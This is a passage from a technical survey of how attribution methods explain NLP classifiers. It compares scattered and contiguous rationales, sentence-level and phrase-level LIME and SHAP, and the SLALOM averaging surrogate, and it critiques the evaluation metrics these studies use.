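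These random figures concern removal, so they don't explain why contiguous rationales had such high sufficiency on Evidence Inference. The classifier may handle a readable passage better than 36 isolated words. Redundancy may also be the reason. An abstract often gives the same finding in its results and its conclusions, so one passage can be enough for the prediction without being necessary for it. Removing scattered tokens can delete the key words from both places. If redundancy is the reason, the two types of rationale are faithful in different senses, and comprehensiveness alone isn't enough to conclude that the passage is a poor explanation.

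### Choosing a rationale for each text

Chrysostomou and Aletras mainly wanted to avoid fixing one scoring method, one length and one type for a whole dataset. Their procedure makes these choices separately for each text:

1. Score the tokens with each of the six methods.
2. Form scattered and contiguous rationales from each set of scores, at every length up to the fixed budget. On long texts, lengths in steps of 2% save time.
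3. Mask each candidate and run the classifier on what remains.
4. Measure how far the new class probabilities are from those for the full text, and keep the candidate with the largest distance.

On MultiRC, this gives up to 120 candidates per text, from combining six methods, two types and ten lengths. The procedure can also hold any of these three choices fixed.

Their main measure of distance is the Jensen–Shannon divergence. If $Y$ and $Y^m$ are the lists of class probabilities before and after masking, and $\mu$ is their average, it is

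$$\text{JSD}(Y, Y^m) = \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Y \,\|\, \mu) + \tfrac12\,\text{KL}(Y^m \,\|\, \mu), \qquad \text{KL}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_c P_c \log\frac{P_c}{Q_c}.$$

Suppose the full text has probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. A candidate that changes them to 0.5 and 0.5 has a divergence of about 0.10, and one that changes them to 0.3 and 0.7 has a divergence of about 0.21, so the procedure keeps the second. Chrysostomou and Aletras also tried the simple drop in the predicted class's probability, which gave almost the same results, and a measure based on perplexity, which did worse.

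The table shows the results when the procedure chooses the scoring method and length for each text, first using one type of rationale and then choosing the type as well. The last column gives the best sufficiency of any rationale with a fixed method, length and type.

| Dataset | Comprehensiveness, scattered only | Comprehensiveness, contiguous only | Comprehensiveness, either type | Sufficiency, either type | Sufficiency, best fixed |
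|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST | 0.55 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| AG News | 0.39 | 0.24 | 0.41 | 0.39 | 0.41 |
| Evidence Inference | 0.86 | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.49 | 0.85 |
| MultiRC | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.12 |

Choosing between a phrase and scattered tokens for each text added only 0.02 to comprehensiveness on three datasets and 0.04 on MultiRC, compared with using the better single type. Some texts evidently do better with a phrase. Choosing the scoring method had a larger effect, raising the comprehensiveness of scattered rationales at the fixed length from 0.28 to 0.41 on AG News and from 0.42 to 0.59 on MultiRC.

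The chosen rationales were also shorter, at about 16% of the text on SST and AG News, 15% on MultiRC and 7% on Evidence Inference. Choosing the length helped contiguous rationales more than scattered ones. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggest that unneeded information in an overly long rationale reduces its comprehensiveness. Another, simpler reason may be that trying several lengths for a contiguous rationale also tries several places in the text. A shorter run can come from somewhere else, as "not bad" and "acting is awful" did above, while a shorter scattered rationale is always part of the longer one.

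### Choosing and testing by the same measure

The procedure selects the rationale whose removal has the largest effect, and comprehensiveness measures the effect of removal, so scoring the selected rationale by comprehensiveness is partly circular. If the selection criterion is the plain drop in probability, the circularity is complete, because that drop is comprehensiveness before rescaling. With two classes, the Jensen–Shannon divergence also grows as the probability falls, so selecting by it gives the same candidate unless removing another candidate raises the probability enough to produce a larger divergence.

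Taking the larger drop on each text would raise the average even if both scoring methods were random, so a gain of this kind proves little. In an invented example, one method produces drops of 0.30 and 0.40 on two texts, and another produces drops of 0.50 and 0.20. Each method averages 0.35, but the larger drops average 0.45.

For the same reason, Chrysostomou and Aletras's experiment removing scoring methods one at a time is weak evidence for their procedure. They found that comprehensiveness fell with each removal. On Evidence Inference, for example, it fell from 0.84 to 0.70 without attention weights multiplied by their gradients. But the largest of several values cannot rise when some of them are removed.

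They argue for choosing by erasure on the assumption, shared with much earlier work, that removing important tokens should change the output most. If that is right, the candidate with the largest effect is the most faithful one available. They also point out that no scoring method is best everywhere. LIME was more comprehensive than attention multiplied by gradients on MultiRC but less comprehensive on SST, so a practitioner who must choose a method in advance may choose badly.

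Zhou and Shah defend a more general version of this argument. They ask why, if a metric really represents the quality of an explanation, anyone would use an explanation that does not optimise it. The obvious objection is Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to become unreliable once people optimise for it. Zhou and Shah conclude that their beam search experiments largely dispel this concern. One of these was the test with planted words, which an attribution method cannot optimise for directly because it has no access to the list of words. Chrysostomou and Aletras ran no such test, so the reassuring results for beam search may not extend to their procedure. Zhou and Shah recommend evaluating explanations in general by whether they help people with a practical task, such as finding spurious correlations in a model.

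Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, argue that a removal test is itself an attribution method. Deleting one token and recording the change is leave-one-out, so the test may measure only how closely another method resembles leave-one-out. They tested this with a BERT sentiment classifier, changing 20% of the words. When they deleted the words, leave-one-out had the largest average drop, at 0.541, compared with 0.477 for a method that scores each word by averaging over the replacements BERT suggests. When they replaced the words with BERT's suggestions, the second method had the larger drop, at 0.391 compared with 0.378 for leave-one-out. HEDGE ranked last in both tests. It ranked first only when they padded the unimportant words, which resembles how HEDGE calculates its scores.

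Ju and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use removal tests to compare attribution methods. That seems too strong, since the reversal between the first two methods depends on a lead of just 0.013. But their results do show that small differences can depend on how closely the method matches the test. HEDGE's narrow lead over leave-one-out in the tests by Chen and colleagues may be one such difference. In the test by Ju and colleagues, which also deleted 20% of the words, HEDGE scored 0.466, well behind leave-one-out. The match is closer still in the study of rationales, because masking the same tokens serves both to choose the rationale and to test it.

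Sufficiency is a better check on the procedure, because the procedure never runs the classifier on a rationale alone. When the procedure made every choice, sufficiency was lower than for the best fixed rationale on all four datasets, partly because the rationales were shorter. When it chose only the scoring method and the length stayed fixed, the sufficiency of scattered rationales rose from 0.37 to 0.44 on AG News but fell by 0.03 to 0.05 on the other three datasets. Still, Chrysostomou and Aletras found that choosing the method for each text gave significantly higher sufficiency than a fixed method in 18 of 24 comparisons. Choosing the method for each text therefore seems to help someone who does not know which method is best, even though it does not beat that method.

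Selecting rationales by the effect of erasing them can also predetermine the result of comparing phrases with tokens. On Evidence Inference, contiguous rationales had a sufficiency of 0.76 when the method and length could vary, but sufficiency fell to 0.49 when the type could vary too. The procedure evidently favored scattered tokens because removing them had a larger effect. Selecting for sufficiency would probably have favored contiguous phrases. The comparison at fixed lengths mostly avoids this problem, since the erasure procedure did not choose the type, length or method for individual texts.

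### A phrase is more than a sum of token scores

The comparison holds length equal, but it chooses each phrase by adding up token scores, so it does not test phrases scored as wholes. As the example of "not bad" showed, those scores can add up to far more than the effect of removing the phrase, so the phrase with the highest total can be a poor choice even when another of the same length would have done well. Chrysostomou and Aletras suggested in the preprint that scattered rationales do better because the classifier usually attends to scattered parts of the text. Another possible reason is that adding token scores fails to find the best phrase.

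Scoring the runs directly would have taken little compute. An 18-word sentence contains only 15 runs of four words, and a 305-word text contains 245 runs of 61. An experimenter could mask each run and keep the one with the largest drop. This would be just as circular as the procedure above, but it would give the highest comprehensiveness any single run of that length can reach, to compare with that of the scattered rationale.

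The contiguous rationales also differ from ordinary phrases because their boundaries depend on the budget and ignore grammar. On short texts, the budget can split a phrase. For the review "It's just incredibly dull", a 20% budget allowed only "incredibly", while a 40% budget allowed "incredibly dull". On long texts, the rationale becomes a passage of several dozen words. A phrase-level attribution could instead divide a 36-word budget among nine separate four-word phrases and so include evidence from different parts of an abstract. The results for SST, where a run has about four words, are therefore the most relevant to phrases. On that dataset, contiguity worsened comprehensiveness by 0.08 and improved sufficiency by 0.03.

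## Sentences as the units of LIME and SHAP

Chrysostomou and Aletras scored each phrase by adding up the scores of its tokens. LIME and SHAP can also score a larger unit directly, by keeping or removing the whole unit in each text they sample. Between 2020 and 2022, two groups of researchers tried this with sentences and a third tried it with grammatical phrases. One of their main arguments was that scoring larger units takes fewer runs of the classifier. Most of the classifiers were BERT-sized or smaller, and the largest was RoBERTa-large.

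### What fewer units save

Ten sentences have $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ subsets, so 500 different samples cover nearly half of them, whereas 200 words have about $1.6 \times 10^{60}$ subsets, too many to sample a noticeable share. *RelShap* (2026) explains that KernelSHAP stops sampling and runs the classifier on every subset when the number of samples allowed for $n$ units exceeds $2^n - 2$, the number of subsets apart from the full and empty texts. The scores then have no sampling error.

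However, LIME and KernelSHAP fit one weight per unit, and fitting 200 weights doesn't require $2^{200}$ measurements. In *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling*, Musco and Witter (2024) modified KernelSHAP to pick a subset size at random and then a random subset of that size. They proved that, for $n$ units, a number of runs proportional to about $n \log n$ is enough for a regression error close to the smallest possible. Ignoring constant factors, that is about 1,060 runs for 200 words and 23 for ten sentences. Using sentences therefore reduces the number of runs by a factor of about 46, which is a large saving but far smaller than the factor of $10^{57}$ by which it reduces the number of subsets. The guarantee is weaker where words interact strongly, because even the best weighted sum then fits the classifier poorly.

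Word scores from LIME vary with the number of samples. Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, explained the same predictions of BERT, RoBERTa and DistilBERT with 1,000 to 7,000 samples and compared the results with those from LIME's default of 5,000. The explanations were 82% and 84% similar on average on two datasets, but only 71.5% similar on IMDB film reviews. The differences were greater for longer texts. On IMDB, small changes in the number of samples changed the explanations greatly when there were fewer than 4,000 samples. A comparison that gives LIME a hundred samples therefore tests it well below the range where its explanations become stable.

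### Removing a sentence or the same number of words

In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) give a second reason to prefer sentences. They argue that removing random words produces out-of-distribution inputs for BERT, while removing a sentence leaves something that still resembles ordinary text.

To test this, they took 10,000 passages from Wikipedia and made two shortened copies of each, one without a random sentence and the other without the same number of randomly chosen words. They then compared the vectors that BERT uses to represent whole texts, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least average distance that one set of vectors must move to match another. The distance from the original texts was 8.6 for the copies without random words and 4.1 for the copies without a sentence. This is direct evidence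 that removing scattered words changes BERT's representation more than removing a sentence of the same length.

In a second test, they trained a simple classifier to distinguish the vectors of shortened texts from those of the originals, using texts from Wikipedia, the New York Times, Reddit and Amazon. Chance accuracy is 0.50. The ranges cover the four sources.

| Model | Five random words removed | One sentence removed |
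|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.79–0.81 | 0.57–0.59 |
| DistilBERT | 0.78–0.79 | 0.56–0.57 |
| RoBERTa | 0.86–0.87 | 0.70–0.76 |
| ELECTRA | 0.91–0.92 | 0.60–0.61 |

Removing a sentence was still harder to detect, even though it took out more text (sentences in the Wikipedia passages average about 27 words). RoBERTa is a partial exception, since the missing sentence could be detected from its vectors fairly often.

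These tests support the claim about strange inputs, but only for texts with one sentence removed. KernelSHAP also samples many texts with almost everything removed, and Rychener and colleagues did not check whether one sentence kept from five is a normal input for BERT. They also did not measure whether a classifier makes more mistakes on the texts with scattered gaps. The result may not extend to phrases either. In the experiments by Chrysostomou and Aletras, masking a random run of consecutive tokens usually did about as much damage as masking random individual tokens, perhaps because a random run rarely ends where a sentence does.

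### Finding the sentence with the answer

Rychener and colleagues then proposed a sentence-level method, GUTEK. It splits the text into sentences and removes different combinations of them, starting with the smallest combinations. It then fits a linear surrogate model to the results, much as LIME does.

They wanted to measure fidelity, which they define as how well an explanation reflects the classifier's reasoning. This is close to faithfulness but differs from surrogate fidelity, which is how well the regression predicts the classifier's outputs. Their benchmark comes from a companion paper, *QUACKIE* (Rychener, Renard and colleagues, 2020). The classifier receives a question and a passage and predicts whether the passage contains the answer. When it correctly predicts that the passage does, the benchmark assumes that the sentence with the answer was decisive. An explanation counts as correct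 if it gives that sentence the highest score. The benchmark uses no human annotators, so a method cannot do well just by matching people's intuitions.

The table shows how often each method was right on the Wikipedia passages. For the word-level methods, Rychener and colleagues added up the word scores in each sentence.

| Method | Samples per text | RoBERTa classifier | ALBERT question-answering model |
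|---|---|---|---|
| GUTEK (sentences) | 10 | 88.6% | 90.5% |
| GUTEK (sentences) | 100 | 91.4% | 90.5% |
| LIME (words) | 10 | 37.7% | 38.5% |
| LIME (words) | 100 | 58.0% | 69.9% |
| SHAP (words) | 100 | 54.9% | 65.9% |
| Plain gradients (tokens) | – | 74.7% | 91.1% |
| Random order | – | 24.6% | 25.4% |

With ten samples each, GUTEK found the right sentence more than twice as often as LIME. LIME had little chance, because ten samples cannot determine the weights of 138 words, the average length of a passage. LIME did considerably better with 100 samples but still trailed GUTEK. Rychener and colleagues report that it also did worse with 1,000 samples on a random subset of the texts. They did not run LIME's default of 5,000 samples, which they expected to take close to 200 days on one graphics processor.

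It is also unclear how much of GUTEK's lead comes from using sentences, because GUTEK differs from LIME in its sampling rule and regression too. Running LIME with sentences as features would have isolated the effect of unit size.

The benchmark is also unusually favourable to methods that remove sentences. To check that the answer sentence was decisive, Rychener and colleagues removed it and found that the probability of "answerable" fell by 0.62 for RoBERTa and 0.70 for ALBERT. Keeping only that sentence lowered the probability by just 0.03 and 0.04. GUTEK also removes sentences. For a text of five sentences, ten samples cover the five single removals and at most half of the ten pairs. A method that removes sentences one at a time should easily find the answer sentence if removing it changes the prediction. A film review with complaints in six places would be a harder test.

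The gradient method scores single tokens without removing any text. On ALBERT, its scores added up by sentence slightly beat GUTEK, and they beat GUTEK's ten-sample version on all five of the benchmark's datasets, but they were well behind on RoBERTa. Token scores can evidently identify the right sentence without treating it as a unit, at least for some models. LIME and SHAP therefore seem to do poorly on this benchmark mostly because they estimate word scores from few samples.

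### Robustness and stability

In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) compared sentences with tokens more broadly. They tested BERT, RoBERTa and distilled versions of both on IMDB reviews (on average 232 words and 10 sentences), medical abstracts (184 words and 8 sentences) and Wikipedia articles (2,603 words and 117 sentences), which the classifier labels as promotional or neutral. They scored sentences with SHAP directly, by removing whole sentences, and indirectly, by adding up token scores.

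They use "robustness" to mean how attributions behave when the model changes. They trained two copies of each classifier that differed only in their random starting weights, and made a third by randomising the layers after the encoder, the main body of the network. An attribution counts as robust if the two trained copies have similar top-ranked units and the trained and randomised copies have different ones. To measure similarity, they took the top 25% of units from each copy and divided the number of units in both lists by the number in at least one.

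With direct scoring, sentences did better in 8 of 12 combinations of model and dataset on the first test and in 10 of 12 on the second. On the Wikipedia articles, tokens were more robust on the first test for all four models. With integrated gradients, tokens did better on the second test in 10 of 12 cases.

However, overlap is hard to compare between short and long lists. For BERT on IMDB, the top sentences of the trained and randomised copies had nothing in common for 49% of reviews, compared with 8% for tokens. But two random picks of two sentences out of ten share nothing 62% of the time, and picks of three share nothing 29% of the time, so the sentence figure is within the range expected by chance. Two random quarters of the words in a 232-word review almost always overlap. The first test has a similar problem. The two trained copies had identical top sentences for 53% of reviews and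 never had identical top tokens, but identical top tokens would require agreement on about 58 words.

A robust attribution can also be unfaithful. Two classifiers can agree on 98% of labels and still rely on different words, and a faithful attribution should then differ between them. Sentence-level attributions could hide that difference. If one classifier relies on "awful" and the other on "tedious" in the same sentence, that sentence could get a similar score for both.

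Stability is a separate property, which Zafar and colleagues measured by running SHAP ten times on the same model and text. With direct scoring, the overlap between runs was higher for sentences than for tokens in every case, by 62 to 67 percentage points on IMDB and by 12 to 36 on the Wikipedia articles. Both unit sizes used a similar number of model runs, since SHAP took $2n + 2048$ samples for $n$ units, or 2,068 for ten sentences and 2,512 for 232 tokens. Ten sentences have only 1,022 subsets apart from the full and empty texts, so random sampling causes little variation between runs.

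This gain in stability comes from giving the classifier texts with whole sentences removed, which leaves fewer weights to estimate, and not from presenting the explanation as sentences. When Zafar and colleagues computed indirect scores by adding up token scores within each sentence, the advantage mostly disappeared, and on IMDB the overlap was equal to that for tokens or up to 5 points lower.

### How much text must go before the label flips

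Zafar and colleagues also report a removal test in an appendix. They measured the flip fraction and counted tokens for both unit sizes, so the comparison is fair in that respect. The table gives the results for BERT with SHAP; smaller values are better.

| Dataset | Tokens | Sentences, scored directly | Sentences, token scores added |
|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | 15% | 61% | 68% |
| Medical abstracts | 25% | 55% | 62% |
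| Wikipedia articles | 38% | 57% | 69% |

Tokens did better than sentences for every model on every dataset, with both integrated gradients and SHAP. Sentence length explains only part of the gap. With sentences as units, the test can stop only at the end of a sentence, so it may count up to one sentence too many. That is about 10% of an average IMDB review, while the gap on IMDB is 46 points.

The sentence scores were far more stable than the token scores, yet removing text by token score reached the decisive words after a quarter as much text had been removed. This is a serious problem for the argument from sampling. The strongest words probably stay near the top in every run, while weaker ones change places with little effect on the test. Zafar and colleagues suggest that the important words are spread over the whole text, so nearly every sentence containing one must be removed before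 the label changes.

Some of the gap may be an artefact of broken text, since tests by Rychener and colleagues suggest that removing text in scattered places produces stranger inputs. Zafar and colleagues do not report results for removing units in random order, for either unit size, so it is impossible to tell how much of the gap comes from this.

Scoring sentences directly worked better than adding up their token scores for all four models on all three datasets, by 4 to 17 points. Both methods rank the same sentences, so neither unit size nor the shape of the gaps can explain the difference. To rank large units, it appears better to remove them whole than to add up the scores of their parts.

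### Sentence highlights for human readers

Zafar and colleagues asked crowd workers to label 50 IMDB reviews or Wikipedia articles. Some workers saw no highlights, some saw the top-ranked words highlighted, and others saw the top-ranked sentences highlighted. The highlights covered at most 10% of the text, and the researchers cut sentences short where necessary to keep to this limit.

| Highlights | Accuracy, IMDB | Accuracy, Wikipedia |
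|---|---|---|
| None | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| Words | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Sentences | 0.84 | 0.65 |

On the Wikipedia articles, workers who saw sentences were also faster than those who saw words, taking about 2,050 seconds on average compared with 3,130. Zafar and colleagues conclude that sentences are significantly more effective, but their tests of accuracy do not support this. The p-values for the difference between words and sentences were 0.03 on IMDB and 0.10 on Wikipedia, both above their corrected threshold of 0.017. On IMDB, workers did best with no highlights. The effective samples are also smaller than the number of answers suggests, because answers from one person are not independent. The 2,150 answers for IMDB came from only 13 to 15 surveys per condition, with 50 answers each.

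The workers were guessing the true label, not the classifier's prediction, so the study does not test faithfulness.

### Grammatical phrases as units

Sentences are much longer than the phrases in most of the earlier comparisons. *GrammarSHAP* (Mosca, Demitürk and colleagues, 2022) uses constituents, which are groups of words that a grammar treats as one part of a sentence, such as "the acting" or "not bad". A program that analyses grammar, called a parser, arranges each sentence into a tree of constituents. GrammarSHAP then runs KernelSHAP at several levels of the tree, from single words up to whole sentences, and always removes a constituent as a whole.

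Standard KernelSHAP replaces removed words with words from each of many background texts in turn. Mosca and colleagues' method, GrammarSHAP, uses mask tokens instead, which made it about 60 times faster. They measured running times for DistilBERT on 20 film reviews and review sentences. GrammarSHAP took 183 seconds per text on average, compared with 3,554 for a version of KernelSHAP that adds word scores together and 2 for PartitionSHAP, which groups words in a binary tree. The 19-fold advantage over KernelSHAP is weak evidence about the effect of unit size, since switching to masks could account for all of it. Mosca and colleagues do not report how many times each method ran the classifier.

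Mosca and colleagues judged the quality of the explanations only by looking at examples. In a review with both praise and criticism, GrammarSHAP marked evidence in both directions, while the version that adds word scores marked only evidence for the predicted class. But the two methods also used different removal operators, and Mosca and colleagues blame the background texts for the one-sided scores. They ran no removal test and name a quantitative evaluation as their first priority for future work. GrammarSHAP therefore shows that SHAP can use phrases as units with a tolerable amount of computation, but it provides no evidence that the resulting scores are more faithful.

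### An exact score for the wrong question

A sentence score can be exact and still hide large, opposing effects of the words in the sentence. Suppose a classifier gives a review containing "The plot is brilliant but the acting is awful" a 0.80 probability of being negative, and this probability falls to 0.40 without "awful", rises to 0.95 without "brilliant" and falls to 0.78 without the whole sentence. Leave-one-out gives the sentence a score of 0.02, although it contains the word with the largest effect in the review. More samples would not reveal these word effects, because the score correctly measures the effect of removing the whole sentence.

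When a sentence has a high score, readers get context but have to work out which words mattered. Rychener and colleagues give the example of a negative review in which LIME highlights "worst", while the full sentence makes clear that the word describes the villain. They think unit size should be chosen for each application, and suggest words for short texts, such as tweets, and paragraphs for very long ones.

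They also mention the compromise of finding the important sentences first and then the important words inside them. For a 232-word review with ten sentences, 2,000 runs of the classifier would cover all 1,024 combinations of sentences and leave about 21 runs for each word in the top two sentences. Spreading the 2,000 runs over all the words would allow fewer than nine per word. The first step could discard a sentence whose praise and criticism cancel out, as in the example above, and the second would again produce texts with scattered gaps.

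## What SLALOM shows about combining token scores into phrase scores

Zafar and colleagues ranked sentences better by scoring them directly than by adding up token scores. Adding scores is right only if the classifier itself adds up separate contributions from its tokens, but attention takes a weighted average. *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* (Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues, 2024) proposes a surrogate model, SLALOM, that also averages. Its formula gives an exact rule for merging token scores into phrase scores, but that rule can't give "not bad" a positive score if "not" and "bad" both have negative scores.

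### A value and an importance for each token

LIME and SHAP give each token one score. SLALOM, short for "Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model", gives token $i$ a value $v_i$ and an importance $s_i$. From these it predicts the log-odds of the positive class, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, which are above 0 when the probability $p$ is above 0.5:

$$F = \sum_i \alpha_i v_i, \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}.$$

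The formula for $\alpha_i$ is the softmax, which transformers also use to turn raw attention scores into attention weights. The weights $\alpha_i$ are positive and sum to 1, so the output is a weighted average of the values.

A token's value is the output that SLALOM predicts for that token alone, and its importance determines how much the value counts alongside other tokens. Suppose "awful" has a value of −3 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of −1. By itself, "the" has a 0.62 probability of being positive. In "the awful", "the" has a weight of only 0.05, and the phrase has a 0.06 probability of being positive. Leemann and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real film review, where "the" had a positive value but very low importance.

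SLALOM can be fitted to a classifier in two ways. SLALOM-eff uses the classifier's outputs for random pairs of tokens from the text, while SLALOM-fidel uses its outputs for copies of the text with up to five random tokens deleted. Two-token texts are quick to run, but they are very unlike the training data. SLALOM-eff therefore shares a weakness with HEDGE, because the scores from both methods depend on how the classifier treats isolated fragments.

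### Why repeated words rule out an additive model

In an additive model, each token contributes a fixed weight, which may depend on its position, and the output is the sum of these weights plus a constant. Leemann and colleagues prove that a transformer cannot compute such a function, except in trivial cases where the output is constant or depends only on the first token. The proof uses texts that repeat a single word:

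1. Give the classifier "perfect", then "perfect perfect", and so on up to $k$ copies.
2. Every copy starts with the same vector and gets the same raw attention score, so the softmax gives each a weight of $1/k$.
3. The attention output is the average of $k$ identical vectors, which is the same vector for any $k$.
4. The rest of the layer therefore receives the same input for any $k$ and produces the same output. The next layer again starts from identical vectors, so the argument extends to any number of layers.
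5. An additive model's output has to change by the weight of each extra "perfect". Unless those weights are zero, the two functions cannot be the same.

The proof leaves out positional embeddings, which BERT and GPT-2 use to represent each token's position in the text. *When Can Transformers Count to n?* (2024) uses the same argument to show that transformers without positional embeddings cannot count words, and notes that adding the embeddings removes this restriction. The special token that BERT places at the start of every text also weakens the proof, which treats it as an ordinary token. If all tokens get equal attention, the start token has a weight of 1/2 next to one "perfect" and 1/3 next to two, so the output can depend on the number of copies. *Counting in Small Transformers* (2024) describes how a small transformer can count this way using a start token.

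Leemann and colleagues respond that, even with positional embeddings, the network would have to undo the averaging for every possible text, and there are far more texts than a network of realistic size could memorise. This is not conclusive, because a network with access to the text's length could recover the sum by multiplying the average by the number of tokens, without memorising any texts.

Their experiments are better evidence. They trained unmodified BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers on artificial texts made from ten words, where the true log-odds were exactly the sum of the words' weights. "Perfect" had a weight of 1.5 and "worst" −1.5. When the test texts repeated "perfect", the transformers' output hardly changed with the number of copies, while simple fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well. A four-layer BERT gave these outputs:

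| Text | BERT's output |
|---|---|
| perfect | 2.5 |
| perfect perfect | 2.5 |
| worst | −2.6 |
| worst worst | −2.5 |
| worst perfect | 0.0 |

To match the first two rows, an additive model must give "perfect" a weight of 0 in the second position. It then predicts −2.6 for "worst perfect". SLALOM predicts −0.05 if "perfect" has a value of 2.5, "worst" has a value of −2.6, and both words have equal importance.

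Texts that only repeat "perfect" are out-of-distribution, since the training texts averaged 15 randomly chosen words. But SLALOM also fitted the classifiers better than a linear model did on new texts like those used in training. For a 12-layer BERT, its mean squared error was 0.19, compared with 0.45 for the linear model. The gap was smaller for a 12-layer GPT-2, at 0.20 compared with 0.26.

### Good predictions and good rankings

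SLALOM does best on surrogate fidelity. Leemann and colleagues removed up to ten random tokens from each text and used each explanation to predict the change in the classifier's output. SLALOM-fidel's mean squared error was up to 70% lower than the next best method's, layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output among the tokens by working backwards through the layers. LIME and SHAP performed much like LRP. Some of the improvement may come from the samples used to fit SLALOM-fidel rather than its formula, because it is fitted to texts with a few random deletions, much like those in the test, while LIME and SHAP are usually fitted to texts with many more words missing.

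SLALOM had no such advantage on removal tests. The table shows the AOPC for deletion (higher is better), averaged over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2 classifiers with at most 124 million parameters. Yelp contains restaurant reviews.

| Method | IMDB | Yelp |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
| SLALOM-fidel | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM-eff | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |
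| Integrated gradients | 0.172 | 0.247 |

SHAP came first on both datasets, although its lead on IMDB was negligible. LIME's low averages are mostly due to GPT-2. For BERT on IMDB, LIME scored 0.875, close to SHAP's 0.881. On Yelp, LIME beat SLALOM-fidel for both BERT and DistilBERT. A surrogate can evidently predict the effect of small random deletions well but rank tokens poorly, perhaps because a removal test soon deletes far more than five tokens.

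A good ranking also doesn't show that a classifier averages its tokens. Even on a simple non-transformer network, SLALOM-eff scored 0.960, compared with 0.948 for LIME and 0.802 for SHAP. Leemann and colleagues also applied SLALOM to a BLOOM classifier with 7.1 billion parameters, but they compared SLALOM's scores with words that people had marked, which tests plausibility, not faithfulness.

The SLALOM paper ranks tokens by $v_i e^{s_i}$, which may have hurt SLALOM's results. The paper derives this score from how fast the output changes as a token starts to fade out. But its calculation gives a rate of $\alpha_i(v_i - F)$, which is proportional to $v_i e^{s_i}$ only when the output $F$ for the whole text is 0. If a text has an output of 3, a token with a value of 1 pulls the average down and removing it raises the output, yet $v_i e^{s_i}$ counts it as positive evidence.

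### Merging token scores exactly

Leemann and colleagues say that SLALOM does not cover the meaning or effect of phrases, clauses or sentences. They give no rule for combining its scores, so the following derivation is not theirs, but it needs only their formula. For a phrase $P$, define

$$S_P = \log\sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i}, \qquad V_P = \frac{\sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i} v_i}{\sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i}}.$$

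SLALOM's output is the sum of $e^{s_i} v_i$ over the text divided by the sum of $e^{s_i}$, where $s_i$ is token $i$'s importance and $v_i$ is its value. A phrase $P$ has importance $S_P = \log \sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i}$, and its value $V_P$ is the average of its tokens' values, weighted by $e^{s_i}$. Since $e^{S_P} V_P = \sum_{i \in P} e^{s_i} v_i$, the phrase adds the same amount to each sum as its separate tokens do. Merging the tokens therefore doesn't change the predictions for the full text or for any text with whole phrases removed.

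The identity is well known in computing. *FlashInfer* (Ye, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses it to calculate attention over separate blocks of text and combine the results without error.

Suppose phrase A has two tokens, both with importance 0, whose values are 2 and 0. Phrase B has one token with importance 0 and value −1. Merging A's tokens gives an importance of $\log 2$ and a value of 1. The table compares this with a shortcut that adds the tokens' values and averages their importances.

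| Scores | Full text | Without B | Without A's first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate tokens | 1/3 | 1 | −1/2 |
| A merged exactly | 1/3 | 1 | no prediction |
| A's values added, importances averaged | 1/2 | 2 | no prediction |

The shortcut is wrong even for the full text, because it counts A's values twice but gives the phrase no more weight than a single token.

The last column shows the information lost by merging. If A's tokens had values of 1 and 1, the merged scores would be the same, but removing one token would leave an output of 0 instead of −1/2. Phrase scores made this way can therefore match the token model when a test removes only whole phrases, but they can never predict more than the token scores they came from.

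Adding leave-one-out scores also fails here, although the model has only three tokens. Removing A's first token lowers the output by 5/6, and removing its second raises it by 1/6, for a total drop of 2/3. Removing the whole phrase lowers the output from 1/3 to −1, a drop of 4/3. With the merged scores, we can calculate this drop directly:

$$F - F_{\setminus P} = \frac{\alpha_P\,(V_P - F)}{1 - \alpha_P},$$

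where $\alpha_P$ is the phrase's weight. In the example, $\alpha_P = 2/3$, and the formula gives $\frac{2}{3} \cdot \frac{2}{3} \div \frac{1}{3} = \frac{4}{3}$. The drop grows disproportionately with the phrase's weight, because removing a phrase also hands its weight to the rest of the text.

### Why two negative words stay negative

A weighted average always lies between its smallest and largest values. If "not" and "bad" both have negative values, the merged value of "not bad" must be negative too, whatever their importances. In the invented HEDGE example, the log-odds are −1.10 for "not" alone, −3.18 for "bad" alone and 2.94 for "not bad". A merged value must lie between −3.18 and −1.10, which corresponds to a probability of at most 0.25.

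A fit to longer texts could get around this by giving "not" a positive value, but it would then get other texts wrong. In the earlier example, the classifier rated "this movie was not bad" and "this movie was" positive, but it rated the sentence negative without "bad" or without "not". SLALOM's output has the same sign as $N = \sum_i e^{s_i} v_i$, and this sum satisfies

$$N_{\text{full}} = N_{\text{without "bad"}} + N_{\text{without "not"}} - N_{\text{without both}}.$$

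The three shortened texts fall on the correct side of 0.5 only if the first two terms on the right are negative and the third is positive. The full sentence is then negative, which is incorrect, so no choice of token values and importances can classify all four texts correctly.

SLALOM also ignores word order, so "not bad" and "bad not" get the same prediction. *Order-sensitive Shapley Values for Evaluating Conceptual Soundness of NLP Models* (2022) tested four transformer classifiers, including BERT and DistilBERT, and found that "not" had to come before "bad" to reverse the sentiment correctly.

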